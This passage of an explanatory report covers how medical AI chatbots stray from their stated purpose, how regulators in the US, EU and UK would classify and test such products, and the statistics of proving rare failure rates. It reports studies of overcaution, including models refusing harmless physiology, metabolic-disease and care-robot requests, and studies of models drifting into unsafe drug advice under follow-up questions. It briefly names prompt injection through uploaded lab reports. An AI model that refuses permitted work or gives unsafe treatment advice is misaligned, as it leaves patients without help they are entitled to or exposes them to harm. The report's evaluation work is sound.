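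The definition of unsafe is strict. Naming the usual antibiotic for an abscess counts as unsafe, even though any medical encyclopaedia contains the same information. Jamil and Schmitt also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and some results, especially Grok's, changed noticeably between two runs with different settings. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often real users get dangerous advice. But all eight models became less safe at the first follow-up, and the follow-ups were things an ordinary worried person would type.

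Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in this experiment but was one of the two best at keeping to an assigned job in Lei and colleagues' test. Although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, a model's default caution about medicine seems to be a poor guide to how well it will follow a written purpose. Configuration A has no written purpose, so its company could rely only on the model's default caution.

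### What a 1% lapse rate means

Suppose the clinic's app leaves its stated purpose in 1% of replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 replies in a conversation stay in scope is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. So about 18% of such conversations leave scope at least once:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Replies in the same conversation are not independent, because the model reads everything that came before. If the overall rate stays at 1% but the lapses cluster, they affect fewer conversations. For example, 200 lapses across 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each would affect about 182 conversations if the lapses were independent. If they came in runs of five, they would affect only 40 conversations, but each of those 40 patients would get five untested replies in a row.

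Jamil and Schmitt's results show this clustering. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 20.4% of first messages, 65.8% of second messages and 56.0% of third messages. If unsafe replies had been independent across messages, 88% of conversations would have contained at least one, but only 74.2% did. This suggests that the model replied safely throughout some scenarios and unsafely more than once in others.

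Suppose instead that the 1% is the chance that a conversation that has stayed in scope so far leaves it at the next reply. The 18% then holds whatever happens after the first lapse, but the total number of lapses can be much higher. If conversations never returned to scope after a first lapse, about two replies in 20 would be out of scope on average, which is close to 10% of all replies. Lei and colleagues tested how one lapse affects later replies by starting conversations with a human-resources assistant with a disguised off-topic question that the model had already failed to refuse. Llama-3.3's refusals of plain off-topic questions then fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, and its refusals of disguised ones fell from 68.9% to 2.8%. Two other models still refused nearly all the plain questions but far fewer of the disguised ones.

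A company that wanted only 1% of 20-reply conversations to leave scope could allow about one out-of-scope reply in 2,000, assuming lapses are independent. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 6,000 test replies with no lapses. Ending every conversation after five replies is easier. If 1% of replies left scope, that limit would cut the share of affected conversations to about 5%, though the patient could open a new one.

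### Instructions, training and filters

A system prompt influences how the model responds. Nearly every product has one because it costs almost nothing and the company can change it in minutes. When it fails, the user gets no error message, only a fluent, helpful response to a question the product was not meant to answer, so the company finds out only by reading transcripts.

Repeating the instructions helps, but it can also make a model refuse many questions it should answer. Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to go back to its system prompt. GPT-5's refusal rate on disguised questions rose from 63.4% to 73.4%, with almost no loss of useful answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rose from 37.3% to 93.8%, but it then answered only 56.6% of the questions it was supposed to answer, down from 96.7%.

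Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the job. It changes the model's habits more deeply than a prompt does, and the company can use it to teach the model where to stop as well as what to say, but it doesn't reliably remove what the model already knows. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these leftover general abilities clash with the EU Medical Device Regulation, which expects a maker to identify, estimate and reduce the risks of a device with a known function. A fine-tuned diabetes model can look perfect on diabetes questions and still behave unpredictably on a question about epilepsy, which its trainers didn't think to include. A test set that covers only diabetes won't reveal this problem.

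A company that uses another company's model has even less control. According to Hall Render, the FDA's August paper notes that a third-party foundation model may influence a device's refusal behaviour and content policies. The clinic app's limits could therefore change when the model's supplier changes its policy on medical questions, even if the app company leaves its prompt unchanged.

Filters are separate programs that read the user's message or the model's reply and can block it. They work even when the main model has been persuaded to go beyond its stated purpose, but they can misjudge a message read without its context. "What do doctors usually prescribe for this?" looks like a textbook question unless the filter also reads the earlier message in which the user said they planned to avoid seeing a doctor. Filters that search for drug names and doses would also miss much of the drift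 in mental-health conversations. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) found that the most frequent failures there were overconfident reassurance, taking on the role of a professional, and encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot.

A filter can also act too late. In a few of Weissman and colleagues' preventive-care tests, Llama-3 began giving device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology that it could not help. That looks like an output filter, though the researchers didn't identify the cause. Anyone reading along would have seen the advice first. A product maker can avoid this by holding back the reply until the filter has checked it, though this slows the conversation.

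### Giving the model less to decide

The remaining methods narrow what the user can ask or what the model can decide. A restricted interface might replace the empty text box with buttons for "explain my latest result" and "what should I ask at my appointment". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats its author's earlier advice to limit inputs and outputs so that users cannot turn a cleared device into ChatGPT. Any box that still accepts free text weakens these limits, because patients will type their real question into a field marked "notes". The company will then see odd entries in that field or people giving up on the app.

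With retrieval, the software searches a fixed library, such as the clinic's approved leaflets, and tells the model to answer from the passages it finds. This controls the source of the facts, but not how the model applies them to a patient or what it does when the search finds nothing. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with altered medical evidence, some of it hazardous to follow, and the evidence often misled them. A check of 1,600 sampled outputs found no refusals. Without any evidence, the models generally still answered. The library therefore needs as much checking as the model, since the model will repeat a leaflet's mistake in a confident answer that cites the leaflet.

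A fixed protocol takes the clinical decision away from the model. In UpDoc's insulin app, a calculator follows a professional's rule while the model handles the conversation. This is the strongest limit because engineers can test every path through the rule. The model could still record the wrong number or add its own remark around the correct dose. The company can check for both by comparing what the patient said with what the app recorded and the text it displayed.

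A sensible product would combine several of these methods, but their failures overlap. A disguised question that gets past the system prompt may well get past a filter built on a similar model, so a company can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate rates.

### Refusing too much

The FDA's August discussion paper proposes ten benchmark elements, one of which is "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". According to Innolitics, the tests would include hostile prompts, emotional manipulation, gradual drift over a long conversation, and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an uploaded laboratory report. Over-refusal would also count as a failure, so a model could not pass by refusing everything.

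The FDA would test the finished product as users receive it, not the foundation model alone. That is sensible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's very different results with and without a written job suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. The agency is also interested in how conversations develop. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the example of a tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive. In the FDA's view, ending a directive reply with "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

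The paper sets no pass mark. The FDA accepts that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as Digital Health Insights reported. A workable test would need to measure at least how often the model answers out-of-scope questions and how often it refuses in-scope ones. Lei and colleagues combine their two measures into a single score that weights both equally, but a clinic would not. Refusing to explain an HbA1c result is an annoyance, whereas refusing to recognise dangerously low blood sugar could kill someone, and so could giving a confident opinion on chest pain.

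Current models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) measured outright refusals across nine languages and found a rate of 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and none for Gemini 3 Flash. The older GPT-4o refused no questions in English, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. A test only in English could easily miss these refusals.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the items on five of eight benchmarks. On two sets of exam questions, the refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. On a set of rare-disease cases, the model refused nearly all those involving inborn metabolic disorders. No factor measured in the study fully explained the pattern. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), however, Claude Fable 5 refused only 3 of 610 mental-health conversations.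 Claude Opus 5 refused 10, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients.

A company building a metabolic clinic's app on Fable 5 might therefore find that the model would not discuss the clinic's patients. But a cautious model doesn't always refuse harmless requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for care robots, and the models least likely to carry out harmful instructions were generally no more likely than others to refuse harmless ones. The exceptions included Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused 25.9%. Both were also among the three models that held out best in Jamil and Schmitt's conversations.

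### Where blocked users go

Delegates at the MHRA's AI Airlock workshop in February 2026 wanted makers to build technical guardrails into medical AI products because they thought disclaimers offered too little protection. But they were concerned that people may lose interest in a regulated product that keeps declining to answer, and instead ask a general-purpose assistant, which may have no such limits. To address this, according to the MHRA, they strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources.

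The delegates' prediction about users is plausible, though it was a judgement and not a measurement. OpenAI's experience points the same way, since even people who had its separate health space mostly asked their health questions elsewhere in ChatGPT. If users won't switch to another part of the same app, they are unlikely to put up with a clinic app that sends them away when the other assistant is already on their phone. Strict limits on C, the regulated product, could therefore make it safer but move some of its riskiest questions to A.

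There is also a case for the recommendation. Jamil and Schmitt cite a US survey in which 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said they had skipped a visit to a health provider. If an assistant names an antibiotic for someone with a spreading infection instead of urging them to go to hospital, they may delay urgent treatment.

But a ban on medical advice would remove much that is useful. The share of ChatGPT conversations about health peaks in the early morning, when few doctors' surgeries are open, and some Copilot users ask health questions on behalf of a child or an elderly parent. The emergency advice in Weissman and colleagues' experiment included calling an ambulance, starting CPR and giving naloxone. Bystanders should do all of these, so a rule that treated such advice as a violation would be hard to defend.

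The recommendation would also be difficult to carry out. The MHRA's device powers cover only devices, so the ban would need new law. That law would have to define medical advice, and the delegates themselves thought the same suggestion could be medical for one person and not for another. The experiments suggest that a general assistant under such a ban would refuse harmless questions about physiology and still have a fair chance of answering a dangerous question that a user rephrased as general education.

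A narrower rule would do more good. Jamil and Schmitt's safe replies could explain the danger, discuss what the illness might be and urge the user to get care. The model only had to withhold the specific drug, dose or way of getting it from someone who had a serious condition and had said that they planned to treat it alone. Asking general assistants to remember that plan for the rest of the conversation is a modest demand by comparison, and it still allows discussion of the 6.8% result.

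### What this means for A, B and C

Configuration A has no written medical purpose to enforce. The line about medical advice states the company's position but doesn't constrain the model. A user who mentions the 6.8% result and a relative's leftover diabetes tablets might get a sensible refusal at first and a dose two messages later. Whatever its legal status, the company can and should reduce this risk with training and with filters that check the whole conversation. But it can't honestly promise that the general chat will never give treatment advice, and a regulator shouldn't accept a "not medical advice" line as evidence that it doesn't.

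Configuration B has a purpose, but a confused one. The company says that the health mode is not for diagnosis, then invites people to upload a blood test and ask what it means. No filter can allow an accurate explanation of an HbA1c of 6.8% and block the suggestion of diabetes, because an accurate explanation has to include that suggestion. Martin and Peile make a similar complaint about ChatGPT Health in *AI in Medicine*, arguing that its intended use covers diagnosis from symptoms and that it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for other purposes. Since July, OpenAI has also let the assistant use health records in any conversation, which removes the one boundary that was easy to enforce.

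The company behind B could limit the health mode to charts and general information, which current methods can enforce fairly well through a restricted interface. Otherwise, it should state the purpose the feature actually serves and test the model against that. Adding stricter instructions to the present design would mostly make the answers vaguer.

The company can keep Configuration C close to its purpose if it doesn't rely on the model alone to stay within it. Even with doctors' treatment rules and approved explanations in place, the app should check each reply before the patient sees it. Tests should concentrate on neighbouring medical subjects, because patients will ask about those. The app also needs a good response to messages outside its purpose. If a patient says they have felt hopeless since their result arrived, the app should tell them whom to call and alert the clinic instead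 of simply refusing to answer.

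## Setting the risk class and the evidence needed before release

The clinic app in configuration C could fall into a different risk class in each of the US, the EU and the UK. Knowing the class isn't enough for the company to decide how to test the app, because the usual methods for testing medical software rely on the developer being able to list what users will enter.

### New types of device in the US

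By law, a new type of device in the US starts in class III, the highest, whatever its risk. A company can avoid that class with a 510(k) submission if its product is similar enough to an older device. The product may use different technology, but the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Otherwise, the company can use a De Novo request to ask the FDA to create a new category in class I or II. The FDA agrees if general controls, plus special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

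UpDoc's insulin app could use a 510(k) because a calculator still worked out the dose. In configuration C, the model itself suggests the treatment change, so the FDA's reviewers would have to judge whether the advice was medically sound, which they did not have to do for the calculator. The company would therefore probably need a De Novo request. If the FDA decided that no set of controls could make the advice safe enough, the app would stay in class III and need premarket approval.

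Once one company's De Novo request succeeds, its competitors can compare their own products with that company's in a 510(k), and they know from the special controls which tests to run. This gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to go first.

Configuration B, the health mode, has no obvious predecessor either, since it explains any blood test to any adult. But a De Novo request has to state an intended use, and the company behind B states in a notice that B is not intended for medical use.

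### Rule 11 in the EU

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Monitoring software is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I, which would include few health assistants that qualify as devices.

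Almost any medical advice could contribute to a death, so a literal reading would put much software in class III. The MDCG's guidance avoids this by considering both how serious the patient's situation is and how much the output influences the decision. Software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is in class III, while software that only informs a decision is in class IIa. Configuration C would probably be in class IIb, although a notified body could argue for class III because a wrong insulin dose can kill.

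Using fixed rules for the treatment decision, as UpDoc did, might matter less in the EU than in the US. Rule 11 bases the risk class on the decision and the possible harm, whether the advice comes from a language model or a calculator.

Under EU guidance from 2020, the evidence for software should show that its output has an accepted link to the condition, that it processes its inputs correctly, and that the results are clinically useful for the intended patients. HbA1c's link to diabetes is easy to document, but clinical usefulness is much harder to show for an app that explains results in its own words. For a class III device, the Regulation normally also requires a clinical investigation, meaning a study in people. Whether C is in class IIb or III could therefore decide whether the company has to run a trial.

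In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would change Rule 11 so that more low-risk software could be in class I. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. It could help the maker of configuration B, which is probably in class IIa now, but would matter much less for an app that advises on insulin.

### Self-declared class I in the UK

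The UK's rules are based on older EU directives, which had no equivalent of Rule 11. The UK rules treat software as an active device, which is in class IIa if its maker intends it to allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes. Most other software is in class I by default. The maker of a class I product declares that it conforms, and no approved body examines the evidence first.

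The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare criticised this arrangement, in which the company that benefits from a low class also chooses it, in its September 2026 report. The MHRA may have no reason to look at the choice until something goes wrong. TORTUS, the note-taking tool, is a declared class I device, while Limbic has a class IIa product. A hospital buyer comparing the two could easily take the lower class as a sign of lower risk, but it also means that fewer people have checked the device.

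The table gives likely classes if each configuration is a device.

| Product | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: health mode | Class II, through De Novo | Class IIa, or a class under the separate diagnostics regulation | Class I or IIa, depending on what counts as direct diagnosis |
| C: the model suggests treatment changes | Class II through De Novo, or class III | Class IIb or III | Class I or IIa |
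| C with doctors' fixed rules | Class II, through a 510(k) | Class IIb, or possibly IIa | Class I or IIa |

### The FDA's grid

In its August discussion paper, the FDA suggested another way to judge the risk of generative AI, a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently a function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes four positions on this axis, with the FDA's own examples. At the lowest, the software gives information without directing any action, such as a score for someone's risk of a future heart problem. At the second, it gives information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, it acts under a health professional's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts alone.

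The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on the grid. It ranks much higher any advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin, even though both are only information. Software that prescribed antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving stroke treatment by itself.

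Lenz compared the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As software acts more independently, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so harm becomes more likely.

The FDA would judge directiveness by the substance of an output. Hall Render explained that advice becomes more directive as it gets more specific, personal or focused on an action, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not undo this. For example, an assistant might tell the user with the 6.8% result, "People with your numbers usually start on metformin, but talk to your doctor." The user now has a particular drug in mind, and may have a relative who keeps some at home.

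Several other factors could move a function up the grid. Patients often can't tell when an output is wrong, and a generalist may miss an error that a specialist would notice. The FDA also wants to pay closer attention to functions that measure something or perform a diagnostic test, since the user usually can't check the result independently. It would assess a conversation by the path it is likely to take. It would also count sending people to hospital unnecessarily as an error, because of the cost, anxiety and loss of trust.

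By these standards, telling a user in configuration B that a 6.8% result suggests diabetes is mildly directive, and an error would rarely do immediate harm. If the same user mentions constant thirst and vomiting, this may be a diabetic emergency, and a reassuring reply could be fatal. The same assistant therefore covers a large part of the grid, so the company cannot assign it a single position and could only plan for the most dangerous conversation it expects the assistant to have. Configuration C starts high on the grid because it directs changes to treatment.

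### What the grid doesn't decide

The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the grid doesn't determine whether a function is a device, what class it belongs in or how much evidence it needs. Covington noted that the FDA had not explained how positions on the grid correspond to classes I, II and III, or how much scrutiny to expect in each region. A company can place its product high on both axes and still not know whether to budget for a laboratory test or a trial.

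Covington also warned that formal policy could be years away. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA set its practice through individual decisions. If the same thing happens here, other companies will learn more from a clearance like UpDoc's than from the grid.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents both device makers and model developers, supported the grid but wanted the FDA to use it only for managing risks and planning evidence, because it feared the grid would become an unofficial classification system. It also wanted objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a product on each axis. Without them, two companies could describe similar apps differently, and companies might design products around the boundaries between categories.

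The request for worked examples is reasonable, because experts in the MHRA's workshop found it hard to agree where explanation becomes diagnosis. The Chamber's objection to presuming that patient-facing tools carry more risk is weaker. It argued that a tool offering information to discuss at a future appointment is quite different from one recommending an immediate change of medication. That is true of the tools as designed, but the difference depends on the patient waiting for the appointment, which the company cannot control.

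### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing before release, modelled on how doctors qualify. Examiners test trainee doctors' knowledge and judgement on a sample of the cases they might meet, and senior doctors then supervise their work. The FDA would similarly start with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing products, and then ask for confirmation in realistic clinical conditions.

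Innolitics' account of the paper lists ten benchmark elements. The descriptions in the table's middle column follow that account, and the examples for a diabetes app are hypothetical.

| Element | What the FDA would examine | Example for a diabetes app |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device escalates, and whether it does so too much or too little | A patient with very high readings starts vomiting |
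| Keeping to its scope | Resistance to manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing too much | A patient asks about a breast lump |
| Calibration | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Guidelines differ on the HbA1c target for a frail patient |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | A patient taking metformin develops kidney failure |
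| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and settling on an answer too early | High readings follow a week of missed tablets |
| Handling numbers | Doses, unit conversions and implausible values | A laboratory reports 51 mmol/mol instead of 6.8% |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, and wording that encourages too much trust | A frightened patient asks whether they will go blind |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations | The same question arrives in ten different wordings |
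| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents and literacy | A patient dictates readings in a strong accent |
| Acting as an agent | Planning, noticing tool errors, and stopping for human approval | The app prepares a repeat prescription |

The FDA wouldn't apply every element to every device. The last one is only for products that carry out tasks in several steps. The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. A second language model could do some of the grading if it were equally independent. The FDA also recognises that a model may have been trained on a public benchmark, in which case a high score proves little. According to Wilson Sonsini, one remedy the FDA raised is for qualified third parties to keep test sets that companies never see.

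The next stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, which expose patients to the device to increasing degrees:

- retrospective evaluation, in which the device answers questions that real patients asked in the past
- shadow deployment, in which it runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its answers
- standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients
- clinician adjudication, in which doctors judge its handling of real cases
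- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA hasn't decided what to compare a device with. It suggested a panel of clinicians or the performance of a typical doctor. It also asked whether the fair comparison is sometimes the care a patient would have had without the device, which may be a long wait or no care at all. The choice could change the result, because an assistant that explains a blood test less well than a diabetes specialist might still be much better than waiting three weeks for an explanation at the next appointment.

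The doctor analogy has limits. The Chamber preferred to test defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, because a general finding of "competency" could suggest human-like abilities. The analogy also raises a legal difficulty, since American states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the agency received more than 500 comments, which offered widely different advice.

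### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI's health product has already been through an independent test similar to the emergency element of the FDA's list. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ChatGPT Health, soon after its January launch, could tell people how urgently they needed care. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, for a total of 960 replies. Three doctors had used clinical guidelines to decide the correct level of urgency.

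Half of the cases had a single correct answer. ChatGPT Health did best on those of middling urgency.

| Correct advice | Cases | Replies | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The emergency result attracted the most attention, because the assistant told people to wait a day or two in 33 of 64 replies (52%). The four emergency cases covered only two scenarios, with two versions of each: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the assistant made no such error in 128 replies. The 52% error rate is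 therefore good evidence of a serious weakness with one asthma scenario, but not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

The way the assistant made the errors is still worrying. It noted that the asthma patient's carbon dioxide was rising, a sign of failing breathing, but dismissed this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred when the case included laboratory results, and some replies described the patient's potassium and creatinine as reassuring. This problem could be common in a health mode that invites people to upload laboratory reports, although there were too few emergencies to show whether laboratory data generally makes such errors more likely. Across all cases, the added findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%.

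The assistant's suicide safeguard was also inconsistent. In one case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 replies when the case contained only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood results. The banner appeared in four of 14 suicide-related cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that such products might need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

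The format of the test may have contributed to the errors. Each prompt made the assistant choose one of four letters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to the study, pointed out that the prompt also forbade clarifying questions and demanded a numerical confidence score. It argued that models behave differently when they pick letters than when they write freely. It concluded that researchers have to measure the effect of their own format, but not that natural conversation makes a model good at triage. A pass in an exam format would be just as hard to interpret as a failure.

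Later tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) also asked chatbots to choose one of four levels of urgency, and they underrated an emergency 23 times. They rated their confidence "high" in all 23 of those answers, but also in 95.6% of all answers with a confidence rating. A company therefore couldn't use these confidence ratings to decide which answers to send to a nurse.

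*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies. The NHS checker, which is ordinary rule-based software, missed one, an acute form of glaucoma, and recommended a call with a nurse. Five cases are too few to rank the products, but this is the type of comparison with existing care that the FDA has in mind.

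### When people use the answers

All of these tests give a model a complete, well-written description of the case, which real patients seldom provide. Ramaswamy and colleagues cited controlled studies in which people using a chatbot left out symptoms and misapplied its advice even when it was correct. The errors they found in their own test occurred even with complete descriptions, so they expected real use to go no better.

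The most direct evidence comes from randomised trials with members of the public. An Oxford-led team, Bean, Payne and colleagues, published a preregistered one in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Ranji, a hospital doctor, discussed it alongside the ChatGPT Health test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He concluded that real-world triage will be the decisive test for patient-facing tools, and that human clinicians currently do better at it. A trial with users tests the whole exchange, including what people think to mention and what they do afterwards, which a benchmark can't test.

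Trained users have a different problem in that they may rely on a model when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases, with a model's answer and the passages it cited. The invitation did not tell them that some answers or citations were wrong. The doctors were more accurate with the model's help, but they also accepted some of its mistakes. The model was right on about 86% of the questions in the pool, so doctors could come to trust it and then miss its errors.

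This result raises a problem for the US exclusion for decision-support software, which relies on a professional being able to check the basis for a recommendation. The doctors in this study could read the cited passages, but that did not prevent the false reliance. The result also supports the FDA's idea that testing should sometimes cover the doctor and the software together. A company that reported only the model's accuracy would not show which errors its users failed to catch.

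### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the company behind configuration C wants to show that its app gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies. The usual method is to collect many test replies and count the failures. If each reply has a probability *p* of being dangerous, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company needs enough replies for that chance to fall to 5% when *p* is at the limit it wants to rule out:

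(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
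|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A single dangerous reply therefore increases the required testing by more than half. The company also has to set the number of trials before it starts. If it keeps testing until the results look good, the 95% confidence level is no longer valid.

OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If a limit allowed one in 10,000 of them to receive a dangerous reply, more than 30,000 people could receive one every week. The same rate would be much easier to tolerate in a clinic with 2,000 patients.

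Somebody also has to grade the replies. A doctor spending two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours to grade 30,000, so companies will want a second model to grade most of them. Innolitics recommends having people grade a sample of perhaps 1,000 and using that to prepare an automated judge. In Jamil and Schmitt's experiment on unsafe medicine advice, GPT-4o's labels matched the doctors' about 94% of the time. A judge that wrongly flagged 6% of safe replies would produce about 1,800 false alarms in 30,000, and a person would have to read them all. Missed failures are worse because nobody sees them. If the judge catches only 80% of dangerous replies, the company needs 37,500 trials with no failures detected to support the same claim as 30,000 with a judge that catches every one.

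### Why a chat box needs more than 30,000

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what users will ask. If a dose calculator accepts only a few numbers, the company can test the whole range of inputs. Before releasing a chat box, the company doesn't know the range of questions users will ask, and the doctors who write test questions choose tidier and more typical cases than patients bring.

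A random sample would also consist mostly of harmless questions. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. A random sample of 30,000 conversations would contain about three such cases. The app could handle all three correctly, pass the test, and still fail as many as 63% of patients with ketoacidosis, since an app with that failure rate would get three cases in a row right 5% of the time.

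The company can deal with this by testing dangerous situations separately. To show a failure rate below 1% for each of 20 kinds of emergency, it needs about 300 trials of each without a failure, or 6,000 in all. But it has to choose the 20 kinds, and the results don't cover any others. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no missed emergencies among their four textbook cases, so a company that had tested only those would have thought its product was safe.

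The trials also have to differ. Running one case 300 times mostly shows how the model handles that case. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of replies for each case and ρ is how similar those replies are, from 0 to 1. If a company tests 1,000 cases 30 times each and ρ is 0.5, its 30,000 replies count as about 1,900 independent ones. With no failures, it can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 650, which is far higher than 1 in 10,000. If nothing has failed, the company can't estimate ρ from its own results, so it has to borrow a value from elsewhere or collect more cases.

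The models in Jamil and Schmitt's tests became less safe at the first follow-up question, so a test made up only of opening messages would miss many failures. The company would have to treat each conversation as one trial and simulate the patient's side of it, and the simulated patient may not behave like a real one.

Doctors don't have to meet this standard, and no medical school could show that its graduates give dangerous advice less than once in 10,000 consultations. This is the best argument for the FDA's competency approach, which would accept a sample of judgement instead of a proven failure rate. But doctors make different mistakes from one another, and colleagues often notice them. If a model has a blind spot about one kind of asthma attack, it affects every user who has that kind of attack. A product used by millions should therefore need stronger statistical evidence than an individual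 doctor does.

The FDA hasn't proposed any sample sizes. It recognises that the usual calculations, which start from a measurable effect on patients, may not suit studies of open-ended replies, and it asked for advice on how to choose sample sizes. It also asked whether monitoring after release could make up for some uncertainty before release.

### Deciding what the device must do

Under ordinary quality rules, a company first writes down its design inputs, the requirements a device must meet, and then tests the finished device against pass marks taken from them. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, reads the FDA's paper as discussing what standard to measure a generative device against, but not how a company should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks the FDA should arguably have addressed that question before discussing risk or testing. Lenz also observes that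 "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" are largely new names for verification and validation, the checks device companies already carry out.

The objection is strong, because a benchmark score has no meaning until someone decides what score is good enough for a particular job. Suppose the clinic app answers 92% of questions about low blood sugar correctly. That may be excellent for questions about which snacks to carry, but disastrous for a patient who is becoming confused and needs sugar at once. A requirement for C could read: "If a patient reports a glucose reading below 70 mg/dL, the app first tells them to take fast-acting sugar." Testers can check that in thousands of wordings, and a reviewer can see why a failure matters.

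Shared benchmarks would still help reviewers compare products, and they might reveal weaknesses that the company's own requirements overlooked. But a company that starts with a benchmark will tend to design its product to pass it, and the benchmark's author may not have considered that product's patients.

For configuration C, the company could write perhaps a few dozen such requirements with the clinic's doctors and test each one separately with varied cases. It could then run the app in shadow mode at the clinic. If 2,000 patients each had one conversation a week for 12 weeks, it would collect 24,000 conversations, but they would come from only 2,000 people and include very few emergencies. Actors could simulate some emergencies. If the model still wrote treatment changes, a reviewer would have good reason to also ask for a prospective study, because only a study could show whether patients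 who followed the advice had better blood sugar.

The company behind Configuration B would have trouble with the first step. Its users can upload any test result, so it would need requirements for anaemia, thyroid disease, kidney failure and everything else a laboratory can test for, each with its own emergencies. It could start with a list of results the health mode will explain, give a fixed response to the rest, and add a test to the list only after checking how the assistant handles it.

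## Dividing duties between model developers and product makers

Test results apply only to the version of a product that was tested. In configuration C, the diabetes clinic's app, another company supplies the model and can change it even if the app company's own code stays the same. The app company could then have excellent test results for a model the app no longer uses.

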